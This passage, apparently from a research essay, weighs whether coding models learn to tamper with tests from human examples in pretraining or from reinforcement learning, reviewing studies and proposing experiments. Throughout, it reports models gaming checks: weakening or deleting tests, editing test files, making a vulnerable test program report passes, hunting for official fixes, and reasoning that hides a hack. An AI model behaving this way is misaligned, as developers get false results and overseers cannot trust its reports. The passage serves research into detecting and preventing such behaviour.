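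A snapshot is not enough to estimate the conditional rate $c$, because it has no record of the failures that developers fixed properly. Reasons attached to skip markers, such as "fails since the tax change", help to estimate what share of skips followed a failure, but $c$ is the share of failures that led to a skip. Kim and colleagues attributed 40.6% of disabled tests to hiding a failure, but this is also a share of disabled tests, so it cannot be used as $c$ either.

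### What pull requests could add

Commit histories and pull requests contain code before and after a change, so they can show how a developer responded to a failure. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million pull requests from 274,000 repositories and reconstructed the files before and after each change. A study could use such a collection to estimate the conditional rate:

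1. Find changes that began with a failing test, using saved test results or by running the tests again.
2. Compare the test and the code it checks before and after the change.
3. Record whether the developer fixed the code, corrected the test, weakened it, deleted it or left it failing.
4. Divide the number of weakened tests by the number of failures.

If developers fixed the code in 850 of 1,000 failures, corrected the test in 100, weakened it in 30 and deleted it in 20, the conditional rate would be 3%, or 5% if deletions are counted.

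The hard part is finding the failures, because many happen on a developer's own computer and the developer fixes them within minutes. Those that reach a shared record are probably harder to fix than average, so the estimate may be too high for failures in general. The estimate could still be a fair comparison for coding agents, which often work on difficult problems.

The study should also start from the raw pull requests. Zhu and colleagues kept only 18.59% of theirs for training. They dropped those that nobody approved or merged, which would include any that a reviewer rejected for weakening a test. They also required a change to at least one source file, so a request that only edited a settings file to exclude tests would be missing. Even the raw requests may not show a test skip that the developer added and removed before merging, although the individual commits may.

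### Models that cannot solve the task

Rogero reports that models increasingly cheat on tests. There is fairly good evidence that they are most likely to take shortcuts when they are stuck. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts at their number puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini. The model occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, and cheating accounted for about 1.2% of the attempts that passed.

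In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 tasks from large software projects and ran each model three times per task. Nearly every model tried to find the official fix instead of working out its own. These attempts were rare on easy tasks and most common on the hardest ones. The models could read files but not edit them, so the study does not show whether they would weaken tests.

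Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in reinforcement learning on tasks that leaked the answer. That may be right, but the study examined only finished models, and a habit from pretraining that grew stronger later could look the same. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using two small models that had not been through reinforcement learning, on the grounds that such training could affect the hacking under study.

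### What reinforcement learning amplifies

Prime Intellect tested how common a behavior has to be before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using one particular word. The company ran a separate experiment for each word:

| Word | Share of stories with it at the start | Training steps until half the stories had it |
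|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

A lower starting rate slowed the amplification but did not prevent it. Prime Intellect concludes that a behavior can be amplified even if it is rare in pretraining data. A low rate of weakened tests in a corpus would therefore not rule out a human origin. However, using a word is much simpler than editing a test, and it was rewarded directly.

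Some behaviors may still be too rare to reinforce. In the experiments in *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong forum post, the hacks that emerged were often simple and obvious. The model almost never produced cleverer ones, so training had no chance to reward them. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's result. If training runs for 500 steps with 1,000 attempts each, a behavior with a starting rate of 0.16% will appear once or twice per step on average early in training. A behavior with a starting rate of one in 10 million has only about a 5% chance of appearing at all during the run, unless training indirectly makes it more likely.

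The training setup also has a large effect. Across 325 runs, Deng and colleagues measured how many steps passed before at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Models reached that point sooner when they made more attempts per task. Four task orders designed to delay hacking postponed it by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones. In one environment, hard-coded answers were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the visible tests, but hard-coding eventually dominated. The starting rate therefore doesn't reliably predict which shortcut will become most common.

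### Documents first, then reinforcement learning

An experiment from 2026 comes closer to testing the whole argument. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in three stages:

1. The models continued pretraining on about 47,000 artificial documents. These described three ways to make the test program report a pass for code that had not earned one, and called them misaligned.
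2. The models learned to follow instructions from 50,000 ordinary conversations, after the researchers removed any that mentioned reward hacking or related terms.
3. The models went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward depended mainly on the vulnerable test program, and the instructions did not mention hacking.

All four models learned to hack. The researchers also ran a stricter check that the three tricks could not bypass, and the models' pass rates on the vulnerable program rose above their pass rates on the stricter check. One model mainly used a different trick from the others, and another began hacking later and did it less often.

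The controls suggest that the documents and the reinforcement learning were both necessary. Hu and colleagues trained versions of two of the models with only one or the other, and these seldom passed even the vulnerable program. They then showed passing solutions from each version to 14 other models and counted how often those models hacked too. None did after seeing solutions from a version trained only with reinforcement learning. The highest rate after seeing solutions from a version trained only on documents was 2.1%, compared with 84.9% for solutions from a fully trained version. This test measures what the control models had learned only indirectly, but its results agree with their low pass rates.

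This is good evidence that text from before reinforcement learning can affect whether a model discovers a hack, but weaker evidence that human habits matter. The models trained on the documents shortly before reinforcement learning began, and the documents focused on a few tricks, whereas weakened tests in a real corpus are scattered among trillions of other tokens. The documents also explained the tricks and condemned them, so they gave the models knowledge rather than examples of people cheating. In a related experiment, describing hacks in the instructions was enough for the models to learn to hack, even when the instructions forbade it, though they then learned more slowly.

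If a model's behavior depends on what it knows about skip markers, it might learn all it needs from pytest's own documentation. The number of skipped tests in the corpus would then have little influence.

### The case for human habit

Khalifa and colleagues also found evidence that earlier training matters. Only two of the eight models they tested learned to hack the number puzzle through reinforcement learning alone. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 of o4-mini's passing attempts, including the 1.2% that cheated. After further reinforcement learning, two of the six cheated in over 80% of attempts at their peak. Another two stayed below 20%, and one almost never cheated.

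The share of cheating examples mattered as well. In a test with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, Khalifa and colleagues set the share to 5%, 10% or 20%. For one small Qwen model, hacking leveled off at about 19% with the 5% share and between 45% and 52% with the higher shares. They contrast this with a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, in which a fixed number of harmful examples was enough regardless of dataset size. If the number matters more than the share, even a low rate of weakened tests could teach the pattern, because the corpus is so large that it would still contain many of them.

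Earlier examples may also influence which hack a model learns. A model that had seen o4-mini's cheating changed the test file in nearly all of its hacks, while a model that learned through reinforcement learning alone never did and changed the puzzle instead. This fits the idea that models pick up test tampering from examples, but it compares only two models, which differ in size. The examples also came from another AI model, so they are not evidence about human code.

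Suppose one model is pretrained with weakened tests and another without them. If both tampered with tests equally often before reinforcement learning, and took up tampering equally quickly afterwards, that would be strong evidence against the human-habit view. Finding almost no weakened tests in the corpus would also count against it, though models could still have learned the habit from pull requests, tutorials or forum posts.

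### The case for trial and error

Two of Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to hack without any fine-tuning on cheating examples, so such examples are not always necessary. Prime Intellect's word experiment also supports this. People don't habitually add "Tuesday" to stories about ancient forests to please a grader, but the model could produce the word, and the reward made it common. Likewise, a model that can edit files can delete an assertion even if no one has shown it how.

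On this view, the corpus gives the model a general ability to write and edit code, and the flawed reward then teaches it to hack. The variation between training setups in Deng and colleagues' runs fits this view well. Some researchers have had difficulty producing hacking, which fits less well. Six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models did not learn it through reinforcement learning alone, and EleutherAI found it harder than expected to produce in Qwen 3 models. A supporter could reply that these models needed more attempts or harder tasks.

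The trial-and-error view would be in trouble if a model pretrained without weakened tests failed to learn tampering even with a flawed reward and a very large number of attempts, while an otherwise identical model pretrained with them learned it easily. One experiment could therefore test both views:

| Pretraining corpus | If human habit is the main source | If trial and error is enough |
|---|---|---|
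| Weakened tests left in | The model learns to tamper | The model learns to tamper |
| Weakened tests replaced with sound ones | It learns much later or not at all | It learns about as quickly |

Replacing the tests is better than deleting them, because a model that has seen less test code may also be worse at editing tests. Both models should get the same reinforcement learning, repeated in several separate runs, because Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs of one setup differed. The result might well fall between the two predictions. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

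### Comparing a model with its corpus

A test that takes fewer resources is to compare how often a model initially weakens tests with how often test-weakening patterns occur in its pretraining corpus. The corpus must be public and the model must not have had reinforcement learning, so a StarCoder2 model would suit. An older corpus is better, because AI-written code can make the two rates match for the wrong reason.

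For the overall rate, the study could take test files from repositories outside the training data, cut each one off partway through, and have the model write the next test case. The same detector and codebook would then label both the model's test case and the human-written one it replaced. For the conditional rate, the model would receive projects with a failing test and a request to fix the problem. The study would count how often the model weakened the test and compare that with what developers did about similar failures in pull requests. A model fresh from pretraining may need some fine-tuning to follow such requests, and the fine-tuning examples must not contain weakened tests. The count should rely on the model's edits rather than its reasoning, because the reasoning of Hu and colleagues' models often hid or disguised a hack.

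Suppose that 2% of the test cases in the corpus are weakened and that developers weaken 3% of failing tests. If a model matched both figures, its behavior would be consistent with imitation. If it wrote weak tests 2% of the time but weakened failing ones in only 0.01% of attempts, it would have learned the pattern but not the habit of using it when a test fails, and reinforcement learning would be the more likely source of later tampering. A rate far above 3% would be harder to interpret. The model may weaken more tests because it can fix fewer bugs than a person, so the comparison should also include failures that the model can sometimes fix.

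A match between one model's rate and its corpus's rate could be a coincidence, and CodeLlama's self-assigned variables show that a model can greatly exceed the human rate for other reasons. Comparing several models trained on corpora with different rates would give stronger evidence. If models trained on corpora with higher rates also had higher starting rates, that would support the human-habit view. Otherwise, the result would count against it.

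A starting rate of zero would be difficult to establish. If a model weakened no tests in 3,000 independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.12%. "Tuesday" started at a similar rate, 0.16%, and spread to nearly half of the stories in 100 steps.
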